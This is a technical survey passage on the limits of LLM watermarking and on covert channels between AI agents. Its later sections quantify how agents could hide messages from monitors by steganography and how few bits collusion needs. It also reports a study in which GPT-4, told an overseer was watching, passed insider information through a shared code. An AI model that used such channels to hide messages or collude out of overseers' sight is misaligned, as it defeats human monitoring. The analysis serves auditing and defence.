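*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved this bound for every statistical watermark and showed that suitable designs reach it. In the paper's example, three texts have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The detector can catch at most 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3 of the output, so it misses at least a third. For a deterministic text, the miss rate is at least 1 − α.

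Because of this bound, average entropy can be a misleading guide to how often a watermark can be detected. The agent that opens half of its messages with "Task complete." has 6 bits of Shannon entropy in its openings. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, no distortion-free watermark could be detected in more than 50.1% of those openings, because the stock phrase adds only 0.1 percentage points to the 50 that the other openings can contribute.

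Allowing distortion weakens the limit, but a large improvement in detection requires a large distortion. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event under two distributions. If the watermark may change the distribution of texts by ε in total variation, the lowest possible miss rate falls by at most ε. To detect 90% of replies to a question with one fixed answer, a provider would have to change the wording of nearly 90% of them.

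He and colleagues also considered whether a provider could do better by designing the random numbers as well as how the model uses them. The limit stayed the same, but designing the numbers makes possible an optimal detector that doesn't need the model's probabilities. Their optimal designs mostly choose whole texts at once, so a provider would have to adapt them to a model that writes token by token.

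### From surprisal to token counts

At a false-positive rate of 2^(−L), the bound above no longer restricts detection of a text once its surprisal is at least L bits, meaning its probability is 2^(−L) or less. A text of n tokens has an average surprisal of nh bits, where h is the entropy rate, so detecting a distortion-free watermark takes on the order of L/h tokens. At 0.47 bits per token, average surprisal reaches the 20 bits needed for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate after about 43 tokens.

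Lattimore derives a similar floor from mutual information. The marked text and the key's random numbers can share no more information than the entropy of the tokens, and a test needs enough shared information to separate marked from unmarked text. If both the false-positive rate and the miss rate are at most δ, then

n ≥ log₂(1 / (4δ)) / h

At 0.47 bits per token, a distortion-free watermark that draws independent random numbers for each token needs at least about 38 tokens to keep both error rates at one in a million. This is true even if the detector has the model's exact probabilities.

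### Naming one of many users

A provider that gives each of N users a separate key can try to determine which of them obtained a text. Identifying one user among N takes log₂ N bits, so attribution with a distortion-free watermark needs on the order of (log₂ N)/h tokens. Li and colleagues proved that this many tokens is necessary and, for unedited text, sufficient up to lower-order terms.

In this scheme, each user's key is a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. At each position, the program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the token probabilities, and outputs the token whose segment contains the key's number. The key therefore determines the entire text. To attribute a text, the decoder runs the model with every user's key and checks which keys reproduce the text exactly. The key that generated the text always reproduces it, while an innocent user's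 key does so only by chance, with a probability equal to that of the text.

The decoder identifies a user only if the text's surprisal exceeds log₂(N/δ). The text's probability is then below δ/N, so the chance of accusing any particular innocent user is below δ/N, and the chance of accusing at least one is below δ. This guarantee holds for text of any length and for any model.

Li and colleagues illustrate the scheme with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) users and a source that picks between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. This source has about 0.47 bits of entropy per token, so the 32 bits needed to identify a user take about 68 tokens. Setting δ at 5% adds 4.3 bits to the threshold, or about 9 tokens.

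A more obvious calculation gives 112 tokens, the length at which the expected number of innocent keys that reproduce the text by accident falls below one. That number depends on collision entropy, which is only 0.29 bits per token for this source, and 32/0.29 is about 112. But the expected number is a poor guide to a typical text, because rare, highly predictable texts inflate it. They are the main reason it is still about 1,000 at 77 tokens. If all 77 tokens are the likelier one, which happens three times in 10,000, about 1.3 million innocent keys match. The threshold decoder gives no answer for such texts, so it doesn't need the extra tokens that would make them rare enough to ignore.

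Li and colleagues measured three small language models, and the ratio between the two calculations was about 1.6 for each, as it is for the two-token source. In their simulations, the threshold decoder accused a given innocent user at no more than 11% of the permitted rate. A decoder that named any matching key exceeded the permitted rate by a factor of ten to ten thousand.

The figures of 68 and 77 tokens are for an average text, but surprisal varies a good deal between texts of these lengths. By direct calculation, only about half of the 77-token texts from this source reach the threshold, while 98% of 115-token texts do. An operator who wants most texts to be attributable should therefore plan for about one and a half times the theoretical length.

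The table applies the same arithmetic to entropy rates measured in real models. It gives the lengths at which an average text reaches the necessary surprisal.

| Text | Sampling entropy per token | Detection, one false positive in a million | Naming one of 2³² users, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, general instructions | 2.5 bits | 8 tokens | 15 tokens |
| Two-token source, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 43 tokens | 77 tokens |
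| Aligned model, start of a reply | 0.26 bits | 77 tokens | 140 tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b, CUDA code | at most 0.08 bits | at least 240 tokens | at least 430 tokens |

A high average entropy does not help if the entropy is concentrated in some of the texts. Li and colleagues give the example of a source whose texts are all zeros half the time and fair random bits the other half. Its average entropy rate is half a bit per token, but nobody can attribute the all-zero texts, however long they are.

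### Detectable but not attributable

Adding users makes attribution harder without affecting detection, so at some lengths a provider can show that a text is machine-made but not who obtained it. In Li and colleagues' test of the green list on GPT-2, detection was close to certain by about 28 tokens, however many users there were. Attribution reached 50% accuracy at 16 tokens with 256 users, but only at 61 tokens with 2²⁸ (about 268 million). Each doubling of the number of users added 2.3 tokens, which is consistent with the green count's 0.44 bits per token, since a doubling requires one more bit. At that rate, 50% accuracy with a million users would take about 43 tokens, and a provider that named the best match for a 30-token text would probably accuse the wrong person.

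If a watermark is limited to a KL divergence of D per token, attributing a text to one of N users takes at least about (log₂ N)/D tokens. The gap between detection and attribution therefore grows as the mark becomes subtler. In a simulation with a weak bias and 4,096 users, detection succeeded 99% of the time at 1,400 tokens, but attribution was right only 28% of the time. At 2,200 tokens, attribution was right 55% of the time.

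A payload of b bits amounts to a choice among 2ᵇ keys, so a distortion-free watermark needs on the order of b/h tokens to carry it, where h is the entropy per token. At 0.47 bits per token, 64 bits take about 136 tokens, before any margin for false positives. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, proved that the payload per token of a distortion-free mark cannot exceed the entropy rate if errors are to vanish in long texts. They also found that the false-positive allowance α has to be shared among all possible messages, so each gets only α/2ᵇ. Bits that identify a user draw on the same entropy as bits that carry other data.

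The attribution decoder needs the model's exact probabilities, which depend on the prompt, and people who publish a model's answer often leave the prompt out. It also has to try every key, which is feasible for a few million users but not for a 64-bit payload. Li and colleagues leave an efficient method as an open problem. Most importantly, their decoder requires an exact match, so it fails if even one word changes. Nobody knows whether attribution that tolerates edits can also work at (log₂ N)/h, or whether it needs the longer texts that the collision count suggests.

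### Text with little entropy

Tsur and colleagues found that in routine tasks, Llama and Mistral models gave a single token at least half of the probability at more than 90% of positions. Practical detectors need far more of such text than the theoretical minimum. For the two-token source, Aaronson's total grows by an average of 1 per token in unmarked text and about 1.26 in marked text, but each token's contribution varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. Detecting half of the marked texts at a false-positive rate of one in a million therefore takes about 400 tokens, although an average text has enough surprisal after 43. When entropy is low, the length this detector needs grows as 1/h², so halving the entropy quadruples the length.

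Lattimore's detector uses the same watermark but scores the random numbers differently. A chosen token's number averages 0.91 if the token had a probability of 0.1, but only 0.53 if it had a probability of 0.9. The evidence therefore comes mainly from unlikely tokens with numbers very close to 1. Lattimore scores each number U as 1/√(1 − U), up to a maximum, which gives the numbers closest to 1 much more weight than Aaronson's logarithm does. For a constant two-token source, the required length then grows roughly as 1/h. Lattimore also proved that no detector without access to the model can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, if the next-token distributions are independent draws from a suitably symmetric source.

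In brief tests, the new detector did better than Aaronson's on artificial sources with constant low entropy but slightly worse on real text. A rough copy of the model may help more, because it lets the detector skip positions where only one token was likely. If a fraction β of positions have two equally likely tokens and the rest have only one possible token, skipping the rest reduces the required length from order 1/β² to order 1/β. If β is 0.1, the required text is up to about ten times shorter. Chat model output resembles this case because most of its entropy is in a minority of tokens.

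Tsur and colleagues redesigned the watermark as well as the detector. In their framework, the key selects a column from a table that has a score for every token. The program then makes high-scoring tokens more likely under that key, without changing each token's average probability over all keys. SimplexWater uses scores of 0 and 1, arranged by an error-correcting code so that any two tokens have different scores under about half of the keys. If two tokens had the same score under every key, a choice between them would give the detector no evidence. HeavyWater draws its scores from a distribution in which very large values are fairly common, so the few positions with a real choice can contribute a lot of evidence. The Gumbel watermark is a special case of this framework with less extreme scores.

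They tested both designs on financial questions and code completion, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With Llama-2-7B on the financial questions, both designs needed fewer tokens than the other watermarks tested to reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On code, replacing a green list with their designs, while keeping the same seeding method, increased detection strength (the negative logarithm of the p-value) by up to 250%. The theory behind both designs assumes fresh, perfectly random numbers for each token, which hashing earlier tokens does not quite provide.

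Undetectable watermarks that also survive edits used to require much more entropy. The guarantees of earlier schemes based on pseudorandom codes held only when a constant fraction of tokens had a surprisal on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 16 bits, far above what chat models produce. Mazor and colleagues reduced the requirement to one bit in a constant fraction of the tokens in a sufficiently long stretch, regardless of vocabulary size. Their watermark survives random substitution of just under half of the tokens. The proof relies on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography.

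In this result, "random" means that chance determines which positions change, although an adversary may decide in advance what to replace each token with, for instance a synonym. Robustness to random deletions requires either a code that nobody has yet built or the assumption that the prompt is "natural", meaning that the errors from embedding are evenly distributed. Mazor and colleagues call this assumption rather unrealistic for most ordinary language. Their guarantee is a theorem about long texts, with no measured token counts, so an operator cannot yet compare it with the figures for Gumbel or HeavyWater.

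Low entropy also limits how much deliberate editing any watermark can survive. Suppose that each of 2L tokens is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most L tokens, an editor could turn the text into any one of a set containing more than half of all possible sequences. If any sequence in that set escapes detection, the editor can remove the watermark. Otherwise, the detector flags more than half of all random sequences, a false-positive rate too high for it to be useful.

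### Legal duties to mark text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible, so that others can detect it as artificial. China's rules on "deep synthesis" require noticeable labels. California's SB 942 requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text.

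Li and colleagues argue that such laws assume a mark that software can extract from the content, whereas a green list or a keyed draw leaves only a statistical pattern across the whole passage. That pattern can show that a text is machine-made if the text is long enough. A legal duty to identify the user would require longer texts, and the length needed would grow with the provider's number of customers. No distortion-free watermark can meet even the duty to make the text detectable for a one-line factual answer or a short piece of routine code, so a provider would have to rely on a visible label or on metadata attached to the file.

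## How much a covert channel between agents can carry

Agents could send each other hidden messages using the same entropy that carries a watermark. The number of hidden bits cannot exceed the text's entropy from the observer's point of view, and published schemes already come close to that limit. Collusion may need only a few bits, so agents will usually find it harder to agree on a code than to fit their message within the limit.

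### The ceiling

Let V stand for everything the monitor knows before reading a message, such as the visible prompt and the model. The sender wants to hide M, a message of b random bits, and shares a key K with the recipient. The recipient reads the text X and works out M with the help of the key. Then

b = I(M; X | V, K) ≤ H(X | V, K) ≤ H(X | V)

The equality holds because the recipient knows nothing about M before reading the text and everything about it afterwards. The inequalities hold because a text can't carry more information than its own entropy, and a shared key can't raise that limit. If the observer's entropy, H(X | V), is 100 bits, the text can therefore hide at most 100 bits. Allowing a 1% chance that the recipient gets the message wrong raises the limit only to 101 bits, by Fano's inequality, which bounds the recipient's remaining uncertainty given the error rate.

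A text can hide no more bits, on average, than its own entropy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) derives this limit from Shannon's source coding theorem, which states that nobody can encode random data in fewer bits, on average, than its entropy. A text that hid more would encode the hidden data in fewer bits than the theorem allows. A sender could raise the limit by writing less predictable text, but this would make the channel detectable, because Cachin's perfect security requires texts with hidden messages to have the same distribution as ordinary texts, and therefore the same entropy.

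The entropy limit on a covert channel assumes a monitor with unlimited computing power. A sampler with a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ replies to a prompt, so even a very long reply has at most 128 bits of entropy in the strict sense. But a monitor who doesn't know the seed can't feasibly distinguish these replies from ones sampled with true randomness, and a sender could replace them with texts that carry thousands of bits. An auditor should therefore calculate the channel's maximum capacity from the model's probabilities, not from the length of the seed.

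A sender can approach the ceiling in long texts. *Distributional Information Embedding* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for distortion-free schemes, first for tokens drawn independently and then, in outline, for more realistic sources. In short texts, some of the entropy goes unused. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), a perfectly secure sender hides the most information by pairing messages with texts so that their joint entropy is as low as possible, without changing the distribution of either. If the message is one random bit and the text is a single token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even the best pairing conveys only 0.11 bits, although the token has 0.47 bits of entropy.

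An agent can hide less information by editing an existing document than by writing a new one. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* shows that, without noise, the capacity is the conditional entropy of the edited version given the original, subject to any limit on the size of the edits. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that if something alters the text in transit, the capacity also cannot exceed the entropy of the version that arrives.

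### What a sender gains by distorting the text

A sender who accepts some risk of detection can hide more information by choosing unlikely tokens more often. For example, if a model normally gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the sender changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.72 bits per token. The KL divergence from the ordinary text is 0.064 bits per token, so a monitor who knows the ordinary probabilities and accepts one false alarm in a million needs about 312 tokens to detect the change. The sender can hide about 225 bits in that many tokens, compared with 146 without the distortion.

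Smaller distortions are much less risky per extra bit. Changing the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11 adds 0.031 bits of entropy per token, about an eighth as much, but the divergence is 0.0008 bits, about an eightieth as much. For small changes, the added entropy is roughly proportional to the size of the change, while the divergence is roughly proportional to its square.

Pinsker's inequality uses divergence to limit how well a monitor can detect a hidden message. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) applies it to the divergence summed over all tokens. If the total is D bits, the gap between the monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate can't exceed √(D ln 2 / 2). A total of 0.1 bits limits the gap to 19 percentage points. In the two-token example, a sender who stays within this total gains about 3.5 extra bits in 100 tokens and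 35 in 10,000. The gain grows only tenfold over a hundred times as much text because the sender has to make each change to the token probabilities ten times smaller.

This is a form of the square-root law of steganography, which originally described people who hide messages by altering existing images. According to the survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), an imperfect sender who transmits n images has to keep the total payload proportional to √n, or the warden will almost certainly detect it. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a cover four times as large can carry only twice as many bits at the same risk, so the rate per element halves.

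The square-root law is a poor guide to how much a language model can hide, because the model writes the cover text itself. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that a sender with this ability can hide a number of bits proportional to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes conflicting results largely to disagreement over which kinds of sender are realistic. In the two-token example, 10,000 tokens can carry about 4,690 bits without distortion, and the square-root law applies only to the 35 extra bits.

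In *L²·M=C² Large Language Models as Covert Channels… a Systematic Analysis*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for a humorous story in the style of a Shakespeare play and measured the trade-off between how much data they could hide in the output and the risk of detection. The output had an average entropy of 1.15 bits per token, and about 40% of the positions had zero entropy after the top-p cut-off. Their scheme, which slightly distorted the token probabilities, could hide about 0.9 bits per token over 10,000 tokens without a large chance of detection, but no more than 0.8 over 50,000. At 0.55 bits per token, the monitor needed about a million tokens to detect the scheme reliably. The monitor knew the exact model and settings but used only one simple test, and a better test might need less text.

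### Whose entropy counts

The proof of the ceiling uses the observer's entropy, but some of that entropy may come from random sampling and carry no message. Let S be everything the sender knows and the monitor does not, including the hidden message, any key, and confidential text in the sender's context. The definition of mutual information gives

H(X | V) = I(S; X | V) + H(X | V, S)

The text's entropy to an observer is the sum of the covert information and the sampling entropy. The covert information measures how much the text depends on what the sender privately knows, and the hidden message can't be longer than this.

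Suppose an agent privately knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the monitor considers yes and no equally likely. The agent can open a message with either "Hello" or "Good morning", which are equally natural.

| How the agent chooses its opening | Observer's entropy | Covert information | Sampling entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| By the secret answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
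| By the secret answer nine times in ten, otherwise the opposite | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

In every row, the monitor expects each opening half of the time, so a single message doesn't reveal how the agent chose its opening, but a series of messages might. If an agent used the same code to send the same answer in ten messages, all ten would open identically, which would happen by chance only once in 512 cases. A shared key that varied the code between messages would remove this pattern.

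The covert information term also includes anything about S that the message openly reports, so it is an upper limit on the hidden part. For example, if an agent's job is to tell another agent how much stock is left, its message should depend on something the monitor may not know. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that agents can vary the timing of their messages and their use of tools as well as their words. An auditor should include these in X if the recipient can observe them.

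The identity helps to distinguish a tampered sampler from a model whose own probabilities depend on the secret. A tampered sampler leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the random numbers that select the tokens. The model still gives "Hello" and "Good morning" a probability of 0.5 each, but the sampler picks the one that fits the secret. This requires control of the sampling code. The channel can carry at most the sampling entropy that the model would have with an honest sampler, which an auditor can calculate from the next-token probabilities.

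If the model's own probabilities depend on the secret, as in the earlier example of an agent that chooses its greeting at temperature 0, the message can carry the secret without anyone changing the sampler's code. The observer's entropy then limits how much the message can carry. An auditor who measured only the sampling entropy would get a figure near zero and might wrongly conclude that the message could not carry a secret.

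### How close published schemes come

Cryptographers usually report the share of a model's sampling entropy that a scheme turns into hidden bits. In the table, the GPT-2 figures are from Yan and Murawaki's comparison and cover only schemes with zero KL divergence. The other figures are from *Shimmer* (Bai, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which limited each draw to the 100 most probable tokens. Each range runs from the least to the most efficient scheme tested.

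| Model | Entropy per token | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.8–5.9 bits | 2.3–5.9 | 39% to nearly 100% |
| Llama 2 | 2.4–2.5 bits | 1.3–2.0 | 55–81% |
| Llama 3 | 1.7 bits | 1.0–1.6 | 60–91% |
| Mistral | 1.5–1.6 bits | 0.8–1.2 | 47–79% |

Yan and Murawaki hid 128 bits in about 22 GPT-2 tokens using the most efficient scheme. Three people tried to identify which GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 texts contained hidden messages, and they were right 47% to 51% of the time, about as good as guessing.

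An auditor should therefore assume that a capable sender can use nearly all of the available entropy. That entropy varies much more than the efficiency of the schemes. GPT-2's rate in the table is more than twenty times the 0.26 bits per token at the start of aligned models' replies. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) also identifies the low entropy of large language models as a severe limit on capacity.

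Token entropy slightly overstates the most a covert channel can carry, because recipients see text and can't always tell how the sender's model divided it into tokens. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) therefore bases its limit on the entropy of the visible text. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, measured the practical loss in English, Chinese and Japanese. At most 8 in 1,000 sampled tokens came from an unusual division of the text, but a scheme that tracks only one possible division still loses 7% to 9% of the entropy.

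### What the agents must share

The rates in the table assume that the recipient has more than the text itself. Bai and colleagues require both sides to have the same secret key, model and pseudorandom generator. Pang and Bai's scheme also requires both sides to have the full next-token probabilities for any preceding text, and its guarantees don't apply if the sender and recipient have different information about the model.

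Some covert channels require the recipient to recompute the sender's token probabilities, which agents in a commercial system often can't do. The probabilities depend on the sender's whole context, which may include instructions or documents the recipient has never seen, and the provider may not release them in full. Thinking Machines found that server load can change the calculations slightly even with the same model and prompt, and a small mismatch could make the recipient decode the wrong bits. Agents can still use a simple convention that doesn't require these probabilities, such as one greeting for yes and another for no.

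In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Silva, Sala and Gabrys (2024) studied recipients who have no model or only a compressed copy. The sender then has to distort the text. Reliable hidden communication was possible if the sender could at least double a token's probability. Allowing more than a threefold increase helped little when the division of the vocabulary was well balanced. A covert channel can therefore work even if the recipient lacks the sender's model, but the sender has to take a greater risk of detection.

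### The secret collusion study of 2024

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) described what agents would need to communicate covertly and tested how much of this language models could do. The test results are now dated, since the strongest model they tested was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

In one threat model, a monitor can read every message that a group of agents exchange. The agents may use encryption only if the monitor can decrypt it. A stronger monitor can also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate its behaviour. Active monitors can insert messages, and the most powerful can change the agents' states.

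Motwani and colleagues also explain why agents might collude without any intention to deceive. They divide an agent's objective into a main goal, such as increasing a portfolio's value, and conditions on how to pursue it, such as not committing fraud. Suppose collusion helps with the main goal, and the agent incurs a penalty only if the monitor notices. If the penalty outweighs the gain, open collusion scores worse than honest behaviour, but secret collusion scores better than both. Training an agent to raise its score could therefore favour secret collusion.

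The tests covered six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Some tests measured whether two copies of a model would choose the same code without communicating, and others measured whether a model could do the necessary calculations.

| Test | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|
| Choose the same whole number as a copy of itself | About 50% |
| Choose the same simple code | About 56% |
| Choose the same complex code | About 16% |
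| Write matching programs for encoding and decoding | About 22% |
| Encode and decode text in Base64, a standard format | 92% |
| Encode and decode text with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter | 54% |
| Encrypt a message with a shared key, without tools | Failed |
| Coordinate through hidden messages without the overseer noticing | About 26% |

GPT-4 could find the lowest-entropy pairing of messages and texts only in the smallest cases, with two of each. With a code interpreter, it could perform encryption and find these pairings. Larger models generally did better, and colluding models improved relative to overseers of the same ability.

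In a separate case study, GPT-4 acted as an investment adviser with insider information. It was told not to reveal the information and that an overseer was reading its output. It refused to give insider advice about specific companies until the researchers supplied background knowledge that it shared with the user and the overseer supposedly lacked. GPT-4 then used this knowledge as a code to pass on the information. The recipient was a user, not another agent, but the case shows that covert communication can depend heavily on a shared convention.

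Motwani and colleagues also found that training agents not to send hidden messages is generally intractable if the knowledge they share is large or unknown to the monitor. Removing the random number generator may not help either, because an agent with sufficiently varied inputs could in principle compute random-looking choices from them. They concluded that models at the time could not use advanced steganography, and that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk. They expected this to change and recommended continued testing.

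In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that tool-using agents could set up covert channels in tests but seldom agreed on one without prior contact.

### How few bits collusion takes

A 200-token message with an observer's entropy of 0.5 bits per token can carry up to 100 hidden bits. Agreeing on one of eight prices takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. Even at 39% efficiency, the lowest in the comparison of published schemes, the message could carry 13 such choices.

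The next table gives the minimum output length needed to carry messages of different sizes. The lower rate, 0.08 bits per token, is the upper estimate for gpt-oss-120b's CUDA code.

| What the sender conveys | Bits | Tokens at 0.5 bits each | Tokens at 0.08 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| One of eight prices | 3 | 6 | 38 |
| One of a million account numbers | 20 | 40 | 250 |
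| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 256 | 1,600 |
| A 10-kilobyte document | 80,000 | 160,000 | 1,000,000 |

Entropy limits are much more useful against large transfers than against small signals. A thief sending out hundreds of gigabytes of model weights at these rates would need trillions of tokens, but two agents colluding on a price could communicate it within a sentence.

Agents that need to coordinate only most of the time can manage with even less. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, considered one agent that knows some private information X and takes a visible action A, and another that sees only the action and responds with B. If the agents can plan over a long series of rounds, they can achieve a given pattern of behaviour only if

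H(A) ≥ I(X; A, B)

The entropy of the visible actions must be at least as large as the information that the actions and responses together contain about X. If X is one of eight equally likely prices and the second agent always has to match it, the actions need at least 3 bits of entropy per round. If it has to match only nine times in ten, about 2.25 bits are enough.

Agents can also signal through actions other than messages. Cuff and Zhao describe a game in which two players try to guess a random sequence of bits and score only when both are right. Only Alice knows the sequence in advance. Without signals, Bob guesses correctly half of the time. If Alice sometimes guesses wrong on purpose to tell Bob what comes next, they can both be right in just over 80% of rounds. They lose some points when she does this, and anyone who checks her guesses can see the mistakes. Cuff and Zhao also ask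 how much stock-trading systems could communicate through the timing of their trades without reducing their profits.

Collusion may not require a message. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple learning agents came to collude without an explicit communication channel. Two agents that can infer the same price from public information do not need to send it to each other.

To rule out a three-bit signal by limiting entropy alone, an operator would have to keep the message's total entropy, from the observer's point of view, below 3 bits. For a 200-token message, that is an average of less than 0.015 bits per token. A distortion-free watermark with a false-positive rate of one in a million needs about 20 bits, so any text that can reliably carry one also has enough entropy to encode six choices among eight prices, at 3 bits each.

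## Lowering the temperature

An operator can reduce the entropy of agents' messages by lowering the temperature. This quickly weakens watermarks and limits a sender who tampers with the sampler. It doesn't stop a model whose wording depends on a secret, and it can even make that model's signal clearer.

### From temperature to token counts

Dividing every score by the temperature τ before applying softmax has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling:

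pᵢ(τ) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature τ = 1, the odds are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, giving 81 to 1, and halving it again gives 6,561 to 1.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy per token | Tokens for 20 bits of surprisal | Tokens for Aaronson's detector | Detectable share of 100-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
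| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 43 | 400 | at most 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.095 bits | 210 | 7,300 | at most 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.99985 and 0.00015 | 0.0022 bits | 9,300 | 12 million | at most 0.02% |

The last three columns assume a distortion-free watermark and a false-positive rate of one in a million, for which an average text needs 20 bits of surprisal. The column for Aaronson's detector gives the length at which it flags half of the marked texts. The final column applies He and colleagues' bound, which holds for every distortion-free watermark. At a temperature of 0.25, this source writes the likelier token 100 times in a row in 98.5% of texts, which leaves almost no randomness for a watermark to use. Lattimore's detector would lose strength more slowly than Aaronson's as the temperature falls, but it cannot beat the bound.

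Real text also contains some near-ties, where lowering the temperature reduces the entropy much less. At a temperature of 0.25, probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 become 0.58 and 0.42, and the entropy is still 0.98 bits. Two equally likely tokens remain equally likely at any temperature above zero. An operator therefore can't predict the effect of a lower temperature from the average entropy alone, and should measure the entropy again at the new setting.

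### Measured detection rates

*TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) tested watermarks on diffusion language models at several temperatures. The paper's own method marks groups of tokens jointly. On code completion with LLaDA-Instruct, it detected 9.6% of marked texts at a temperature of 0.3 and 39.4% at 0.6. The false-positive rate was 5%, so the result at 0.3 was little better than chance. A Gumbel watermark was detected in 73.4% of marked texts at 0.6, but its code's similarity score against the reference solutions fell from 57.5 at 0.3 to 53.0 at 0.6.

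The method uses temperature to sharpen the model's probabilities before computing the watermark, but always makes the final draw at a temperature of 1. The results still show how sharper probabilities affect a watermark.

*Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) reports a comparable test on two ordinary models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B. The models wrote continuations of news articles, marked with a Gumbel watermark, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. At 0.1, every detector caught fewer than 20% of the marked texts from 100 tokens. At 0.7, all of the detectors caught nearly every text.

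| Model and task | Watermark | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, code | TIDEmark | 9.6% at 0.3 | 39.4% at 0.6 |
| LLaDA 2.1, financial questions | TIDEmark | 40.0% at 0.3 | 79.0% at 0.5 |
| LLaDA 2.1, news summaries | TIDEmark | 29.5% at 0.3 | 78.0% at 0.5 |
| OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, news | Gumbel | under 20% at 0.1 | nearly all at 0.7 |

All of these rates allow 5% false positives, which is far too many for accusing anyone. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allowed only one in 100,000. It tested book reports written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the developer's recommended settings (a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a choice among at most 20 tokens). SynthID-Text was detectable in only 8% of the reports, and marking tokens in pairs raised this to 20%. Ma's test had almost complete detection at the same temperature, but *TTMark*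 used a stricter false-positive limit, cut off the less likely tokens, and used a model trained to follow instructions, which usually has less entropy than a base model.

Low temperatures also make models repeat themselves, which can make a watermark look easier to detect than it is. Repeated phrases produce repeated seeds, so the same random numbers recur in the detector's calculations. *Goodness-of-fit tests* compare the whole distribution of those numbers with the one expected by chance. According to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), such tests stay powerful at low temperatures partly because they exploit repetition.

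Unmarked text can be repetitive too. Ma found that an earlier set of benchmark texts paired marked text generated at a temperature of 0.1 with unmarked text generated at 1. Counting how many distinct numbers appeared was enough to separate the two groups, and it missed at most about 1% of marked texts. An operator should therefore set the detection threshold using unmarked text generated at the same temperature as the marked text.

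### Why biased watermarks last longer

Because a green-list watermark changes the scores, it can create a choice where the model had almost none. How much of this effect remains at low temperature depends on whether the program changes the scores before or after dividing them by the temperature. Suppose the likelier token in the 0.9-to-0.1 example is red, the other is green, and the program adds 2 to the green token's score before dividing. The green token's probability is then 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 0.31 at 0.25. Without the watermark, its probability at 0.25 would be 0.00015.

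When the program adds 2 to the green tokens' scores before dividing by the temperature, the mark can survive even greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest score. A green token then replaces a top-ranked red token that was less than 7.4 times as likely. If the program divides first and then adds 2, the green token's probability at a temperature of 0.25 is only 0.001, and the mark weakens as the entropy falls. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a similar decline. Its watermark needed more distortion at lower temperatures to reach the same strength, and it could not work at zero.

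A persistent mark often makes the model write its second most likely token even where the first was much more likely. This does the most damage in code, where a single wrong token can break a program. In Gu and colleagues' tests on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, a green list was detectable in 65% of programs at a false-positive rate below 5%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 33.4% to 25.3%. Marking only the less predictable tokens raised detection to 79% and the share of tasks solved to 30.1%.

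In Luxembourg and colleagues' tests, the diffusion model LLaDA 2.1 solved 84.2% of the same tasks without a watermark. With a green-list watermark it solved 65.9%, and the detector caught 47.0% of the programs. With a Gumbel watermark it solved 79.9%, but the detector caught only 12.8%.

A provider can recover some of the lost quality with extra computation. *WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) generated one unmarked and four marked versions of each passage, then kept the marked version that best combined a strong mark with similarity to the unmarked one. This raised code-completion scores by an average of 4.7 points.

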